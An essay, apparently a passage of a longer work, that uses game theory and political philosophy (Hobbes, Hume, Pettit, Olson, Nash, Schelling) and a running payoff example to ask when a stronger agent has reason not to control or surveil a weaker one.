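# When agents of unequal power should refrain from controlling or surveilling one another

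## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Non-interference between unequal agents is a problem in both political philosophy and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of aims, such as a person, a firm, a state, a civilization or a machine. Suppose a stronger agent, S, could take over a weaker one, W, plant people inside it, or read its letters, and W could do none of this to S. A large state with a small neighbour is in S's position, and so is a firm whose supplier depends on its orders. The question is whether S, if it is rational, has a reason to hold back, and whether that reason will last.

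S may have self-interested or moral reasons to hold back. A self-interested reason is something S would lose by taking over, such as W's trade, the wages of the guards or the trust of third parties. A moral reason, such as W's claim to run its own life, would still apply if S lost nothing. The distinction matters because the two kinds of argument fail under different conditions. An argument from self-interest can persuade even a callous S, provided S can weigh its gains and losses, but it fails if taking over becomes the better deal. A moral argument doesn't depend on that calculation, but it can persuade only an S that is disposed to consider it. Fondness for W is harder to classify, because an S that is fond of W loses something by hurting it, and an economist would count that loss among S's interests. The figures in the running example leave such fondness out.

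### Power, control and restraint

Power is the ability to change what another agent gets or does, whether or not it consents. Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, used the word more broadly, for a man's present means of getting some future good, so stored food would count as power even if its owner never dealt with anyone else. The narrower sense is closer to the one used in the social sciences. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining*, began from proposals to measure A's power over B by the changes A can cause in B's behaviour. Bosworth (2022), in *Social Power and Non-cooperative Game Theory*, interprets Harsanyi's analysis as saying that power matters because of the opportunity cost of getting others to do what they would prefer not to do. That seems right for S and W. An agent that must give up a great deal to get its way has less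 power than one that gives up nothing, even if both could produce the same obedience.

Control means deciding another agent's actions, or taking its output, without its consent. Infiltration is control gained from inside. Surveillance means gathering information about an agent that it has not agreed to give. Verification is inspection that the agent has agreed to, limited to what shows whether an agreement is holding. Restraint means not controlling or surveilling an agent one could control or surveil, so W does not exercise restraint when it leaves S alone, because it has no choice. A non-interference norm is an expectation of restraint that agents share. Defection means breaking restraint, or leaving an agreement or a coalition (a group of agents that pool their power) in order to take more.

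The last basic term is the fall-back, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. The bargaining literature calls it the disagreement point. When the agents are unequal, the fall-back often isn't fixed, because it depends on what S does after talks break down. W's fall-back is far worse if S invades than if S goes home.

### The running example

A payoff is a number that represents how well an outcome serves an agent's own aims. The table gives payoffs for one period, which could be a year or a generation.

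| What happens in the period | S gets | W gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S leaves W alone, no trade | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| S leaves W alone, trade on even terms | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| S controls W, W submits | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| S controls W, W resists | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| S seizes by surprise everything W has made | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Alone, S makes 20 and W makes 10. Trade adds 6, or 3 each on even terms. Under control, W works less well and its output falls from 10 to 6. W keeps 1 and S takes 5, but S uses 3 to keep W under control, which leaves S with 20 + 5 − 3 = 22. If W fights, S ends up with 6 less than it would have made alone. The surprise seizure works only because W didn't expect it and so had made its full 10. The row covers only that single event, not the periods that follow.

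An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent would gain by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. Suppose there is no trade, no surprise seizure and only one period. S chooses whether to control W, and W chooses whether it would submit or resist. Control with submission is an equilibrium, because S would drop from 22 to 20 by leaving W alone, and W would drop from 1 to 0 by resisting. In a second equilibrium, S leaves W alone and W stands ready to resist. S would drop from 20 to 14 by choosing control, and W loses nothing by being ready to resist as long as S stays out. The payoffs alone therefore do not determine which equilibrium occurs. An equilibrium is also not necessarily good for either agent, or for both together. Control with submission yields a total of 23, whereas trade would have yielded 36.

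The peaceful equilibrium is weak because it depends on S believing that W would fight, even though W would do better to submit and keep its 1 if S did move in. To make its threat credible, W would need a commitment, which is a way to bind itself to an action it would not otherwise want to carry out when the time came. Bosworth looks to reputation for this credibility. Where nobody enforces anything, agents believe threats and offers because of what they think the other side is known for rewarding and punishing.

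With trade and the surprise seizure back in the example, S prefers trade, which yields 23, to standing control, which yields 22. But a surprise seizure yields 30, so S would seize if there were only one period. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* distinguishes cooperative games, in which players can sign binding agreements beforehand, from noncooperative games, in which no mechanism makes agreements binding. S and W are playing a noncooperative game, so any agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that they keep it because no party able to break it would gain by doing so.

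### Being left alone and being secure

Suppose S has left W alone for fifty periods because S happens to be in a good mood. A second W also gets 10 in every period, but its S would lose heavily by interfering. The table shows no difference between these two histories, yet most people would rather be the second W.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) distinguishes interference from domination. One agent interferes with another's choice when it removes an option, replaces it (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do one of these things. It dominates the other when it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak at election time. The worker still speaks only with the employer's permission. The idea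 goes back to Rome, where a slave with an indulgent master was still a slave. In this tradition, freedom as non-domination means being secure against another's power to interfere, rather than being lucky that they don't use it.

Pettit proposes an eyeball test for how much security is enough, under which people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. The test does not require total insulation from that power. Social norms, the wish for esteem or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to keep the more powerful from using some of their powers. This is useful for S and W, who have no court above them. But Pettit has in mind citizens who already live under law, and he holds that law is still essential for defining which liberties need protecting.

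Niko Kolodny objects that this tradition makes domination inescapable. Any crowd of people could in principle band together against you, so on Pettit's view everyone would be dominated by countless groups that do not exist. Pettit answers that an agent dominates you only if it actually exists, can interfere with you, and knows that it can. The possibility that such an agent might come to exist is not domination. I think this answer works for the case at hand. S exists and knows what it could do, so it dominates W, while a league that might one day form against S does not yet dominate S.

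Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* raises a harder objection. If the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, then a mugger dominates a passer-by, and the concept is too broad to pick out the standing social relation that made slavery the model case. Gädeke argues that narrowing the concept to exclude the mugger risks reducing it to a complaint about interference itself. Pettit accepts that the mugger dominates. In the running example, W has reason to fear both the surprise seizure, which corresponds to the mugging, and the control rows, which are more like mastery.

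Pettit is concerned with persons, and he says that the domination of a group matters only through its members. But his definition can apply to other agents too, because by an "arbitrary" power he means simply an unchecked one. The term is descriptive rather than moral, so one can ask of any two agents whether anything checks the stronger. Pettit's list of ways to interfere does not include watching. A spy who never acts on what they learn leaves every option as it was. But surveillance increases S's power to interfere, by showing S which options to remove and when W is least able to object.

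### Hobbes and the strength of the weakest

The classic self-interested argument for peace starts from the claim that nobody is strong enough to do without it. Thomas Hobbes makes this claim in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). Some people are stronger or quicker than others, but the differences matter little because everyone sleeps and can be outnumbered, so the weakest can still kill the strongest "by secret machination, or by confederacy with others".

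Hobbes argues that equality first makes people fight. People of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want the same thing they become enemies. Each then distrusts the other, and the reasonable response to distrust is what Hobbes calls anticipation, which means mastering as many others as one can, by force or trickery, until nobody else is powerful enough to be a danger. This self-interested case for control applies even to an S that wants nothing of W's but worries about what W may become. Hobbes counts spying as part of the same condition, saying that sovereigns who keep forts, guns and "continual spies upon their neighbours" are in a posture of war even when nobody is fighting.

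In *De Cive*, which preceded *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains that victory cannot end a war between equals, since any conqueror is in as much danger as before. Fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life then incline people to make peace. This argument depends on equality, and Hobbes openly accepts that without it the strong may rule the weak. He says in *De Cive* that a sure and irresistible power carries with it the right to rule those who cannot resist. The healthy man may compel the sick one, and the adult the child, to give guarantees of obedience. Releasing someone already in your power would be absurd, since it makes him "both an enemy, and a strong one". Chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, repeats the point that if any man had had irresistible power, he would have had no reason not to use it to rule the rest. Hobbes thought that only God had such power.

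In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers defection through a character called the Foole, who asks why anyone should keep a promise when breaking it would put them beyond the reach of other people's power. Hobbes replies that a gamble does not become wise because it happened to succeed, and that nobody can survive without allies, who will not knowingly accept a person who thinks it reasonable to cheat them. This is a good reply for anyone who needs allies, but no argument so far shows why an S that could stand alone against everyone should keep its promises.

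### Hume's creatures

David Hume took up the case that Hobbes had treated as hypothetical among men. In *Of Justice*, the third section of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that the rules of justice owe their whole authority to their usefulness, and tests this by imagining conditions in which they would be useless. People would not bother with property if nature supplied everything without limit, and they would stop respecting it in a starving city under siege. A good man who fell among ruffians would grab the nearest sword, whoever owned it.

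Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He argues that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing against our will. We would command and they would obey, so our dealings with them would not be a society, which supposes some degree of equality. Our kindness would be their only protection. Rules to restrain our power over them would be useless, because using it would never cause us any inconvenience.

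Annette Baier notes in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that the equality Hume requires is the ability to make others feel one's resentment, and that it adds a third condition of justice to the moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness of his earlier *Treatise*. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (2015), Zagorac writes that justice operates among those who are vulnerable to each other, while humanity governs how we treat those to whom we are not vulnerable. Zagorac finds that humanity gives little protection. People feel it for a wide range of others but mostly help those near them, and not reliably even those. Apart from a few duties, such as those of parents, acting on humanity is admirable, but the weak cannot demand it. W, in Hume's story, is therefore in the same position as Pettit's worker with the indulgent employer.

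Scholars disagree about how bleak Hume meant the passage to be, as Limongi (2025) explains in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*. Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum take Hume to be saying that the powerful have no interest in cooperating with the powerless, so justice has no place between them. Arthur Kuflik and Simon Hope reply that, for Hume, the rules of justice rest on more than self-interest. Limongi thinks Hume is describing a "we" who already have rules among themselves, and asking how far those rules can extend. Hume's next examples give this reading some support. He writes that the superiority of Europeans over the "Indians" had "tempted us to imagine" that they stood to us as animals do, and the wording suggests a mistake. He also writes that men in many countries hold women in something like slavery, yet women are commonly able to break up the alliance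 of men against them. So the strong may misjudge how weak the weak are, and may themselves be a coalition that can break up.

The argument also has a weakness. Hume says that justice is useful to the public, and a rule that kept S from controlling W would be very useful to W, who gets 13 under trade and 1 under control. The rule is useless to the public only if W is not part of it. Hume would say that W is not, because society presupposes equality, but then his conclusion rests more on the inequality than on usefulness. This is a fair objection to Hume as a moralist, but it gives an S that cares only for its own payoff no reason to refrain from control, so the self-interested version of the challenge stands whichever scholar is right.

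Unlike Hume's creatures, the W in the table can hurt S by resisting. By giving up its last 1, it can bring S down from 22 to 14. Even if W never resists, controlling it is somewhat inconvenient for S, because W works badly under orders, needs guarding, and no longer trades. But suppose W could not resist, control used up none of S's resources, and W produced its full 10 under orders while keeping 1. S would then get 29 in every period, against 23 from trade, and nothing in the table would count against taking it. This is Hume's challenge, and anyone arguing for restraint has to say what, if anything, would still restrain S in that case.

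Hume's case depends on what control yields after its costs, so the first thing to settle is how much control is worth to S. That value determines how much S would want in return for leaving W alone, and therefore what bargain the two would strike when one side can threaten the other. Whether terms that come from threats deserve any respect is a separate question, and the one where moral reasons matter most. The next question is whether S would keep its word once the 30 is within reach, which depends on its patience, the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. Keeping an agreement also requires some way of knowing that the other side is keeping it, which raises the question of how much each may watch the other. It makes sense to consider other agents only after these questions, starting with those who see S subdue W and wonder whether S would do the same to them. Last are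 the agents stronger than S whom S has not yet met. The Athenians' argument at Melos, that the strong do what they can, would apply to them too, with S as the weaker party.

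## Working out what control is worth to the stronger agent

S's gain from control is what it takes from W, minus what it spends on keeping control, minus what W would have provided voluntarily. In the running example, S does 2 better by controlling W than by leaving it alone, but 1 worse than by trading with it. Anyone judging a real case has to estimate these three quantities, and fairly small errors matter. If S spent 1.9 on keeping control instead of 3, it would do better by controlling W than by trading with it.

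We start with the case that most favors the stronger agent, S, where using force takes no resources and the goods already exist, and then drop those assumptions.

### Taking when force is free

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, describe an economy based only on coercion. The agents have a fixed, commonly known order of strength, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one holds. A jungle equilibrium is a division of the goods in which no agent wants to add to its holdings anything that a weaker agent holds or that nobody holds. The model limits how much each agent can use, because otherwise the strongest would end up with everything.

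The simplest version in *No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) has as many houses as agents, and each agent gets one. Suppose Ann is stronger than Bob, who is stronger than Cal. Ann and Bob both like the river house best. Bob's second choice is the town house, which is Cal's first choice, and nobody much likes the house on the hill. Ann takes the river house, Bob takes the town house and Cal gets the house on the hill. This division is stable because Ann has her first choice, Bob envies only Ann, who is stronger, and Cal can't evict anyone he envies. It is also the only stable division. If Ann were anywhere else, she would take the river house, and Bob would then take the town house.

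Surprisingly, this outcome is efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off and no one worse off. If another division did, the strongest agent whose house changed would have to prefer her new house. Nobody stronger would have moved, so the house would have come from somebody weaker, but then she would already have taken it.

This is a weak standard of efficiency, since a division can meet it even when Cal longs for the town house and Bob hardly cares about it. In closing remarks separate from Piccione's, Rubinstein says that he is not recommending the jungle. He asks lecture audiences to imagine the first class at a "University of the Jungle" so that they notice what economics students absorb when a teacher proves the corresponding theorem about markets.

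Even the low standard may not be met once agents can be indifferent. Richter and Rubinstein give the example of a strong agent who likes two houses equally and occupies the one the weak agent prefers. A swap would help the weak agent and hurt neither, but the strong agent has no reason to move and the weak agent can't force a move. The same can happen with a surplus. If S holds thirty sacks of grain, can use only twenty and gains nothing by giving the rest away, W may go hungry while ten sacks sit unused. Only a gift or a trade would fix this, so voluntary dealings can be useful even when using force has no downside for the stronger agent.

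Taking looks so good in Richter and Rubinstein's account because of what they assume. The stronger agent appears at the door and the weaker one moves out, without a fight or a guard left behind. The stronger agent always wins, and agents can be ranked from strongest to weakest, although Richter and Rubinstein point out that strength could be circular if one agent beat a second on speed and agility, the second beat a third on speed and strength, and the third beat the first on agility and strength. Agents never join forces against another, and each cares only about its own house. If strong agents also care about where the others live, as an S that worries about its neighbours would, there may be no stable division.

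Production is the most important omission here. Piccione and Rubinstein sketch a version with production, but Piccione concedes it is awkward. The strongest agent may have several ways of making what it wants, and no reason to choose the one that leaves the most for the others. The efficiency result fails in the running example, because S and W would both be better off trading than they are under control.

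### A controlled agent makes less

Unlike houses that already stand, some goods still have to be made, and how much people make depends on how much they expect to keep. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, discusses Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who used his army to put down bandits. The warlords of the time taxed their people heavily and pocketed much of the money, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson argues that a roving bandit takes what he finds and leaves, so his victims have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out will collect again next year, and he collects more if his victims have a reason to work. McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, argue that such a bandit gains by limiting the rate of his theft and making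 the limit clear.

The best rate follows from a line of algebra. Let t be the share of W's output that S takes, and let Y(t) be what W makes when S takes that share. S collects

R = t × Y(t).

Raising t slightly gives S more of what W still makes, but S loses its share of whatever W stops making. The two effects cancel when the last unit S takes reduces W's output by 1/t units. In Olson's example, a ruler who taxes at one-third stops when his last dollar of revenue reduces the country's income by three dollars, because one of those three would have been his. At a rate of one-half, he stops when it reduces income by two dollars. In the running example, S takes 5 of the 6 units W makes, so S should stop there only if taking one more unit would cut W's output by 1.2 units.

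S's best rate depends on how sharply W's output falls as S takes more. Suppose output falls in a straight line from 10, when S takes nothing, to some lower figure when S takes everything. The table shows S's best rate for several of these lower figures, with the cost of keeping control still at 3. It ignores W's need to keep enough to eat.

| Fall in W's output if S took everything | S's best rate | W makes | S takes | S ends with |
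|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| 75% | 67% | 5 | 3.3 | 20.3 |
| 60% | 83% | 5 | 4.2 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 100% | 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 20% | 100% | 8 | 8 | 25 |

In the first row, control is a mistake even though W submits, because S would have had 20 by staying at home. In the last row, control is comfortably better than trade. The 22 of the running example lies between the third and fourth rows. So S most needs to know how much W would still make if S took nearly all of it, and S can't observe this while W is free.

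Usher (2014) argues in *How High Might the Revenue-maximizing Tax Rate Be?* that, contrary to common belief, taxpayers' reactions do not necessarily keep the revenue-maximizing rate well below 100 percent. W therefore cannot assume that S will lose revenue by taking too much. If W would keep working however much S took, the prospect of lost revenue would give S little reason to hold back.

S might also avoid the problem by demanding a fixed tribute of 9 instead of a share. W would keep every unit it made beyond the ninth, so it would have full reason to make all 10. S would then end with 26 after paying its guards, which is more than it would have from trade. But S would need to know how much W can make, and W would need to believe that a good harvest this year won't raise next year's tribute. S has an obvious motive to raise it, and if W expects that, a fixed tribute weakens W's reason to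 produce much as a share does.

A stake in W's prosperity also lowers S's best rate. Olson compares an autocrat, who gains from the country's income only through taxes, with a ruling majority that also earns a living there. If the majority earns three-fifths of the national income and finds it best to transfer another fifth to itself, it stops when the last dollar it takes costs the country $1.25. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, shows that a governing group with a wide enough stake takes nothing for itself and taxes only to pay for public goods. If S could tax W and keep trading with it, gaining 3 from trade for every 10 that W makes, S's best rate in the first row of the table would drop from 50 percent to 35. In the running example, though, W stops trading once S controls it, so S no longer has a trading gain to hold its rate down.

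Olson's argument can also count in favour of control where W is in chaos. The settled bandit has a motive to provide order, roads and anything else that raises output enough to raise his take, so S's rule might increase what W makes. The figures in the running example would then understate the value of control. But Olson is comparing the settled bandit with anarchy, and the W of the example already lives in peace and makes 10 on its own. Olson also remarks that autocrats of all kinds usually claim their subjects want them to rule, so an S that expects to improve W should probably check whether W was doing badly before S arrived.

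### Control and willing effort

Olson's subjects work less because they keep less of what they make. People may also work less because they resent the control itself, even when it takes almost nothing from them. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in an experiment they published in 2006. *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2014) describes the experiment and the dispute that followed.

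Falk and Kosfeld found that demanding a minimum transfer can reduce how much people give. In their experiment, one player, the giver, starts with 120 units and can pass any number of them to a second player, who receives double. Before the giver decides, the receiver may set a minimum. Standard theory predicts that this can only help the receiver, because a purely selfish giver would pass nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one. But when the receiver could demand at least 5 units, the average transfer fell from 25.1 without the demand to 12.2 with it, and the share of givers who passed 5 or fewer rose from about 20 percent to about 50 percent. The minimum raised the lowest transfers, but many people who would have been generous cut back to the minimum.

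Replications by Hagemann, by Schnedler and Vadovic, and by Ploner and colleagues did not find that receivers lost on average by setting a minimum, although most found that some givers cut back. Hagemann's result may be due to a small sample. With only 30 givers in each treatment, Hagemann measured a drop of 5.3 units, almost the same as the 5.5 that Falk and Kosfeld found significant with 72 givers in the equivalent treatment. Ploner and colleagues' result is harder to explain away, because they found drops in some groups of subjects and rises in others.

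Kessler and Leider ran their own version with 464 students, using a minimum of 4 units and varying who imposed that minimum. Each pair could first make a non-binding promise that whoever became the giver would pass 40, which would leave both players with 80. The averages below are for pairs that made the promise.

| How the minimum came about | Partner did not want it | Partner wanted it |
|---|---|---|
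| One player imposed it on the other alone | 29.28 | 23.62 |
| One player imposed it on whichever of them became the giver | 27.27 | 24.95 |
| Both players had to agree to it | 19.78 | 22.22 |

Of the drops in the first two rows, only the first is statistically significant. Transfers rose in the third row, but partly because they started low, as some givers seem to have punished partners who refused to join them in asking for a minimum. A restriction that both sides accept isn't control in the sense defined earlier. So the evidence of damage comes from the one arrangement that resembles S's control of W, in which one side imposes a limit that binds only the other.

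This result has limited scope. A minimum of 4 out of 120 is very light control, and Kessler and Leider conclude that the receiver loses only if the minimum is weak and the giver would otherwise have been generous. When pairs had no chance to make the promise, average transfers were low even without the minimum, and adding it made no significant difference (16.41 without it, 14.91 with it). If S takes five-sixths of W's output by force, it isn't relying on W's generosity, and the little goodwill it loses may be negligible compared with what it takes.

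The effect should matter more when S wants something from W that S can't specify or count, such as good advice, careful repairs or new ideas. In these cases S can enforce only a low minimum, and most of the value comes from what W does beyond that. The effect should also matter more when W has been cooperating willingly than when it never has.

S may not notice the loss, either. In the arrangement where receivers lost money by imposing a minimum, players who had made the promise asked for a minimum more often in the last five rounds than in the first five. People who seldom imposed control themselves cut back most when controlled, while those who often imposed it hardly reacted. S could therefore badly misjudge W's reaction by imagining itself in W's place, particularly if S is used to giving orders.

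### The cost of force

Neither the jungle model nor Olson's line of work includes the cost of using force. In McGuire's version, the king keeps his power indefinitely at no cost. Olson does mention in passing that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond their own food to cover the cost of guarding them. S has to make the same comparison, and the result can change over time. If W becomes more productive while the cost of guards stays the same, holding W may become worthwhile.

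Fighting also uses up resources, and both sides choose how much to put into it. Piccione and Rubinstein cite a 1992 paper by Stergios Skaperdas on the trade-off between producing and coercing where nobody has property rights. In models of this kind, each side divides its resources between the two activities. What both sides produce goes into a common pool, and each side's share depends on how much it put into fighting compared with the other. Suppose S has 20 units of resources and W has 10, and each side's share of the pool equals its share of the total fighting effort. In equilibrium, each puts 7.5 units into fighting. This shrinks the pool from 30 to 15, and each side gets half of it.

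S started with twice what W had, and the two finish level. When either side moves a unit from production to fighting, the common pool shrinks by one unit, and if their efforts are equal, the move raises either side's own share by the same amount. So they have the same reason to fight and put the same amount into it, which is three-quarters of W's resources and three-eighths of S's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer named this pattern the paradox of power. The poorer side fights harder in proportion to its means, so it loses less ground than its poverty would suggest, or even gains some.

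The paradox has limits. If W had only 4, it could not match S's effort. It would put everything into fighting and end up with about 5.8, against 8.4 for S. S would also come out ahead if fighting were decisive enough. If shares depended on the squares of the two efforts, W would have to put its whole 10 into fighting to stay level, and it could not keep up if fighting were any more decisive.

The assumption that S puts its own 20 into the pool is also odd, since a strong agent attacking a weak one usually risks only what it spends. Suppose instead that only W's output is at stake. W divides its 10 between producing and defending, S chooses how much to spend on attack, and each side's share follows its effort, as before. In equilibrium S spends about 1.7 and W about 2.8. W makes 7.2 and S captures 38 percent of it, or nearly 2.8. S ends with 21.1 and W with 4.5. Attacking is still about 1.1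 better for S than leaving W alone, but it is worse than trading. W still spends more on the fight than S does, both in absolute terms and in proportion, because it has more at stake.

Rubinstein points out that when both sides know who would win a fight, the stronger can persuade the weaker to hand over its goods without resistance, and that societies often have rituals that help people recognise who is stronger. S could avoid a fight this way, but the approach works only if W agrees that S would win, and S would still have to spend resources on guards. In the running example, S gets 22 if W submits, 14 if W resists and 20 if S leaves W alone. If W resists with probability q, S can expect 22 − 8q, which is less than 20 when q is above one in four. S therefore needs to be fairly sure that W will submit before it tries to take control.

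### When the estimate favours control

Since S takes 5 from W, control beats leaving W alone if S spends less than 5 maintaining it, but it beats trade on even terms only if S spends less than 2. If S would have to spend 3, it does better by trading, which gives it a reason for restraint even if it cares nothing for W. But the advantage over control is only 1 out of a payoff of 23, and it depends on all three quantities S has to estimate.

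Trade is the part of the estimate most likely to be missing. If W makes only what S already has, or nothing that S wants to buy, the alternative to control is worth 20, and S does better by controlling W at a cost of 3. Olson's argument and the experiments don't change this, because the figures already include the drop in W's output. Hirshleifer's paradox does help a W without trade, but only if W is willing and able to fight.

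Sometimes S wants W's harbour, or the ore under W's fields, rather than W's work. W's effort is then irrelevant, and the case is closer to that of the houses, where taking spoils nothing. S may also want W out of the way because of what W could one day do, which is Hobbes's motive of anticipation. The value of feeling safe would then be added to the 5. Control is also worth more to S when guarding costs less. If better locks, better informers or a more frightened W reduced the cost of control to 1, S would get 24 in every period, and even trade would no longer be the better deal.

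## Working out the bargain when one side can threaten the other

In the running example, S does better by trading with W than by controlling it, so the two should trade. But S can still demand something from W in return for leaving it alone. Trade on even terms gives W 13, and W would accept much less if it believed S would otherwise take over and leave it with 1. Power can therefore change the terms of an agreement even if nobody uses it. How much it does so depends on which threats each side can make and whether the other side should believe them.

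### Sharing the gain over a fixed fall-back

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill should expect to get from a deal, given what each gets without one. He required the agreement to meet four conditions. No other available agreement would make both people better off. If the situation looks the same from either side, both gain the same amount. Removing agreements the two would not have chosen does not change the one they choose. Finally, the choice does not depend on the units used to measure each person's payoffs.

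Only one rule meets all of these conditions. If d is a side's fall-back and u is what it gets from the agreement, the two sides choose the agreement with the largest product of gains:

(u_S − d_S) × (u_W − d_W).

To see why, choose units so that this agreement gives each side a gain of 1. No other agreement can offer gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery that gave such an agreement a small chance, and the first agreement the rest, would have gains whose product is above 1. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a larger set that is symmetric between the two sides and has no total above 2. If everything in the larger set were available, the two sides would have to choose gains of 1 and 1, and removing the extra agreements does not change that choice.

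In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money and swap goods. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would be 56. The two valuations are in different units, so Bill's larger gain doesn't show that he got the better deal.

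The calculation is simpler when the two sides can transfer payoff unit for unit, as they roughly can with money. They then maximize the total and gain equal amounts over their fall-backs. For S and W, with fall-backs of 20 and 10, this gives the even terms of 23 and 13.

But Nash limited his 1950 paper to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. S can affect W's well-being without W's consent, so the bargainers can't simply take the figures of 20 and 10 as their starting point.

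### Choosing the threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats matter. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the model as a two-stage game. Each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and these two threats determine the fall-back. The two sides then share the gain over that fall-back according to the 1950 rule. Each side picks its threat to get better terms in the second stage, and if they reach an agreement, neither carries out its threat.

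With transferable payoffs, S gets its fall-back plus half of what agreement adds. If T is the total from trade, S gets

d_S + ½(T − d_S − d_W) = ½(T + d_S − d_W).

S gets half the total plus half the difference between the fall-backs, and W gets half the total minus half that difference. In the running example, T is 36.

| If the talks fail | S's fall-back | W's fall-back | Difference | S gets | W gets |
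|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S leaves W alone | 20 | 10 | 10 | 23 | 13 |
| S controls W, W submits | 22 | 1 | 21 | 28.5 | 7.5 |
| S controls W, W resists | 14 | 0 | 14 | 25 | 11 |

In all three rows the two sides trade and S leaves W alone. The rows differ only in how much W pays for that. If W would submit, the payment is 5.5, which is more than the 5 that S could take from W by controlling it.

Only the difference between the fall-backs affects the terms, so S wants to make it large and W wants to make it small. If S threatens control, the difference is 21, or 14 if W threatens resistance, which is W's best response. Either is better for S than the difference of 10 it gets by promising to leave. If both sides can bind themselves to these threats, they settle on 25 for S and 11 for W.

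S makes this threat even though carrying it out would leave S with 14 instead of 20. In the fight, S would lose 6 and W would lose 10, so the threat gains S 2 in the bargain, half the difference between those losses. A threat improves the terms for the side making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. If fighting left S with 9 instead of 14, S would end up with 22.5 by making the threat, less than it would get by threatening nothing.

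### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Suppose the talks have failed and W is sure to resist. S would get 14 from fighting and 20 from going home, so it will go home. W can predict this, so it has no reason to give up anything to avoid a fight. According to *Credible Threats* (2025), the literature on refining the idea of equilibrium, including Reinhard Selten's 1975 work, rules out non-credible threats like this one. Unless S has some way to bind itself to carrying out the threat, the terms go back to 23 and 13.

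W's threat has the same defect, because a W that had not committed itself would submit once S was in control. If S knows that, its threat to take control is believable, since S does better by controlling a submissive W than by leaving. The terms therefore depend on which side can commit itself.

| Who can bind itself | What happens if the talks fail | S gets | W gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, or only S | S controls W, W submits | 28.5 | 7.5 |
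| Only W | S leaves W alone | 23 | 13 |
| Both | S controls W, W resists | 25 | 11 |

W gains more from committing than S does and risks less. Suppose W has committed to resist, and S is deciding whether to commit to fight. S gains 2 if the talks succeed and loses 6 if they fail, so it should commit only if it puts the chance of failure below one in four. Now suppose S has committed to fight, and W is deciding whether to commit to resist. W gains 3.5 if the talks succeed and loses 1 if they fail, so it should commit if it puts the chance of failure below seven in nine. If S cannot commit, W does better by committing, whether or not the talks succeed.

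Schelling (1956) explains in *An Essay on Bargaining* how agents make such commitments. An agent can hand the decision to someone whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. A country can station a small force where it cannot escape, so that everybody expects it to fight. A person who visibly carries explosives that would go off in any assault may deter attackers better than one who could still decide not to set them off. Similarly, W could irreversibly mine its own harbour, or give command of its defence to people who would fight whatever the payoffs. In Schelling's phrase, "weakness is often strength", because an agent that cannot back down leaves the other side to decide whether both get hurt.

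S can also make its threats more believable by breaking a large one into small ones. Schelling suggests that a donor who would never cut off aid entirely might believably threaten to cut it a little for each misuse of funds, and a few early cuts would make later threats easier to believe. Reputation also helps the side that has many other negotiations. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has future claims to think of. Similarly, a strong agent often deals with many weak ones, so it may have reason to fight W as a lesson to the others, even if the dispute with W alone would not justify it.

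Either side can also commit itself to a demand. If the alternative is separation, S would accept anything above 20 and W anything above 10. Nash gets equal gains by assuming equal bargaining skill, but Schelling sees no point between these limits where bargaining would naturally settle. If S could visibly bind itself first to accept no less than 25.9, W would do best to take the remaining 10.1. If W moved first, S could end up with 20.1. If both bound themselves to such demands at the same moment, there would be no deal. So 23 is a sensible estimate for S when neither side has an advantage in committing itself, but S or W may well have such an advantage.

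Both tables omit the surprise seizure because S can't use it as a threat. W has to know about a threat for it to work, but the seizure works only if W doesn't expect it. An S that intended to seize everything would keep quiet and sign whatever W proposed.

### Bargaining while the pressure continues

Nash models the talks as a single event, but S and W may negotiate for years while S keeps its soldiers in W's towns. Abreu and Pearce study long negotiations in which each side keeps acting and collecting payoffs until they sign an enforceable contract. Almost any efficient division can then be an equilibrium, because each side's behaviour depends on what it expects of the other. Abreu and Pearce add a small chance that either bargainer is stubborn, meaning that it follows a fixed pattern of demands and actions whatever its interests are. Rational bargainers then benefit from pretending to be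 stubborn. As the chance of real stubbornness goes to zero, the outcome approaches Nash's terms with threats, because either side can secure almost its full share under those terms by demanding that share and carrying out Nash's threat while it waits.

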